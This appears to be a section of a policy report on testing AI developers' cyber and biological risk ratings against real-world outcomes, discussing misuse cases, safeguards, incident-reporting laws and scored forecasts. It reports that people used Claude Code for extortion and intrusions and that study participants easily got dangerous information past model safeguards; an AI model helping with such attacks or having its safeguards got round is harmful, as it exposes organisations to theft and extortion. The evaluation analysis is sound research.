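### Cyber misuse and cyber ratings

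Attacks on computers are common, so cyber ratings should be easier to compare with real events. In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below High for cybersecurity. In one test, the model could not complete a simulated attack on a small online retailer unless OpenAI gave it part of the solution. In August, Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning level for cybersecurity but not its critical level. It reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, in a document that ConductAtlas quotes.

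Serious misuse was already happening in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November, it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few.

These cases show that a model can be useful to criminals well before it can carry out a whole attack alone, so a rating below High is not a forecast that nobody will misuse the model. The cases do not show that OpenAI's and Google's ratings were wrong. They involved Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so there was no rating to check. People also chose the targets and directed the attacks, whereas OpenAI's test measured how far a model could get largely by itself.

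The 2026 incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are evidence about how the models behave, but they do not show how often criminals misuse them.

A proper test would compare misuse rates across models with different ratings. Raw counts would mislead, because popular models attract more criminals as well as more ordinary users. If one model has 50 known cases among 100 million users and another has five among 5 million, the second has a tenth as many cases but twice the rate. A company that monitors its users closely will also find more misuse than one that does not, and the developer of a model that people run on their own computers may not see any of its misuse.

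### Why harm is hard to predict and count

Catastrophes are too rare for the case-control method that Allodi and Massacci used, which needs many cases. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.3%. A year without one favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 0.997 / 0.99, or about 1.007. It would take more than 400 years without a catastrophe to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1.

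Safeguards make it harder to check ratings against real harm, as patching does for CVSS, because a high rating triggers action to prevent that harm. Suppose that without safeguards, a model rated High would have a 10% chance of leading to serious harm and a lower-rated model a 1% chance. If safeguards cut the High model's risk by 95%, to 0.5%, the lower-rated model becomes twice as likely to lead to harm, and the ratings appear reversed even though they were accurate.

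After finding uplift in the radiological plans in its study, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test. If nobody misuses the released model to make such plans, that will not show whether the original finding was right.

Uplift trials can avoid the problem by testing models without their safeguards, as Hong and colleagues did. But such trials cannot measure how well the safeguards work, and weak safeguards would change the outcome less. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

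Trials also take longer than the usual gap between model releases. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, suggests running such studies about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. The trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was a fixed cost, so adding another model to a future trial would be fairly cheap. This schedule would work only if developers could still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

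### Incident reports as outcome data

New laws could supply some of the missing records. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* says members of the public can submit reports too. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

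California keeps the incident reports it collects confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Outsiders cannot match these totals to ratings without model names, just as they could not check CVSS scores against a KEV catalog that gave only the number of exploited flaws each year. The state could run the comparison itself, or publish each incident with the model's rating at release and the safeguards in force, leaving out the company's name. With so few leading developers, though, readers might guess the company.

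Much ordinary misuse may also go unreported. A California Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The extortion of 17 organisations would probably fall far short of that. Reports of failed attempts and near misses would be more useful for testing ratings because there should be more of them. Developers would have to report them consistently, because otherwise the company that disclosed the most would look the most dangerous.

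### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasts of events that will be settled within months can provide a test sooner. With each new model, a developer could publish the probability that an independent trial will find that the model at least doubles novices' success. Suppose the developer says 30% and an outside assessor says 10%. Their forecasts can be compared by Brier score, the measure that the makers of EPSS use, in which lower is better. If the trial finds no such effect, the developer scores 0.09 and the assessor 0.01. If it does find one, they score 0.49 and 0.81. Either could do well on a single question by luck, but a few dozen questions would begin to show whose judgment was more reliable.

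Parry and colleagues' survey already includes such forecasts. After seeing the trial's results, the median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat of the same size would be a weak test of either figure, because if the true rate were 7%, chance alone could easily produce a result from about 3% to 13%.

The same people also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Before they saw the trial's results, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Afterwards the range narrowed considerably, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By then they had also seen one another's forecasts, so the range may have narrowed partly because they wanted to fit in.

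Parry and colleagues also asked about a larger uplift, in which a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median respondent would then put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7%, which means they expected a fivefold improvement in laboratory success to roughly double the danger. This is one of the few published estimates of how uplift translates into harm, and it is based entirely on opinion.
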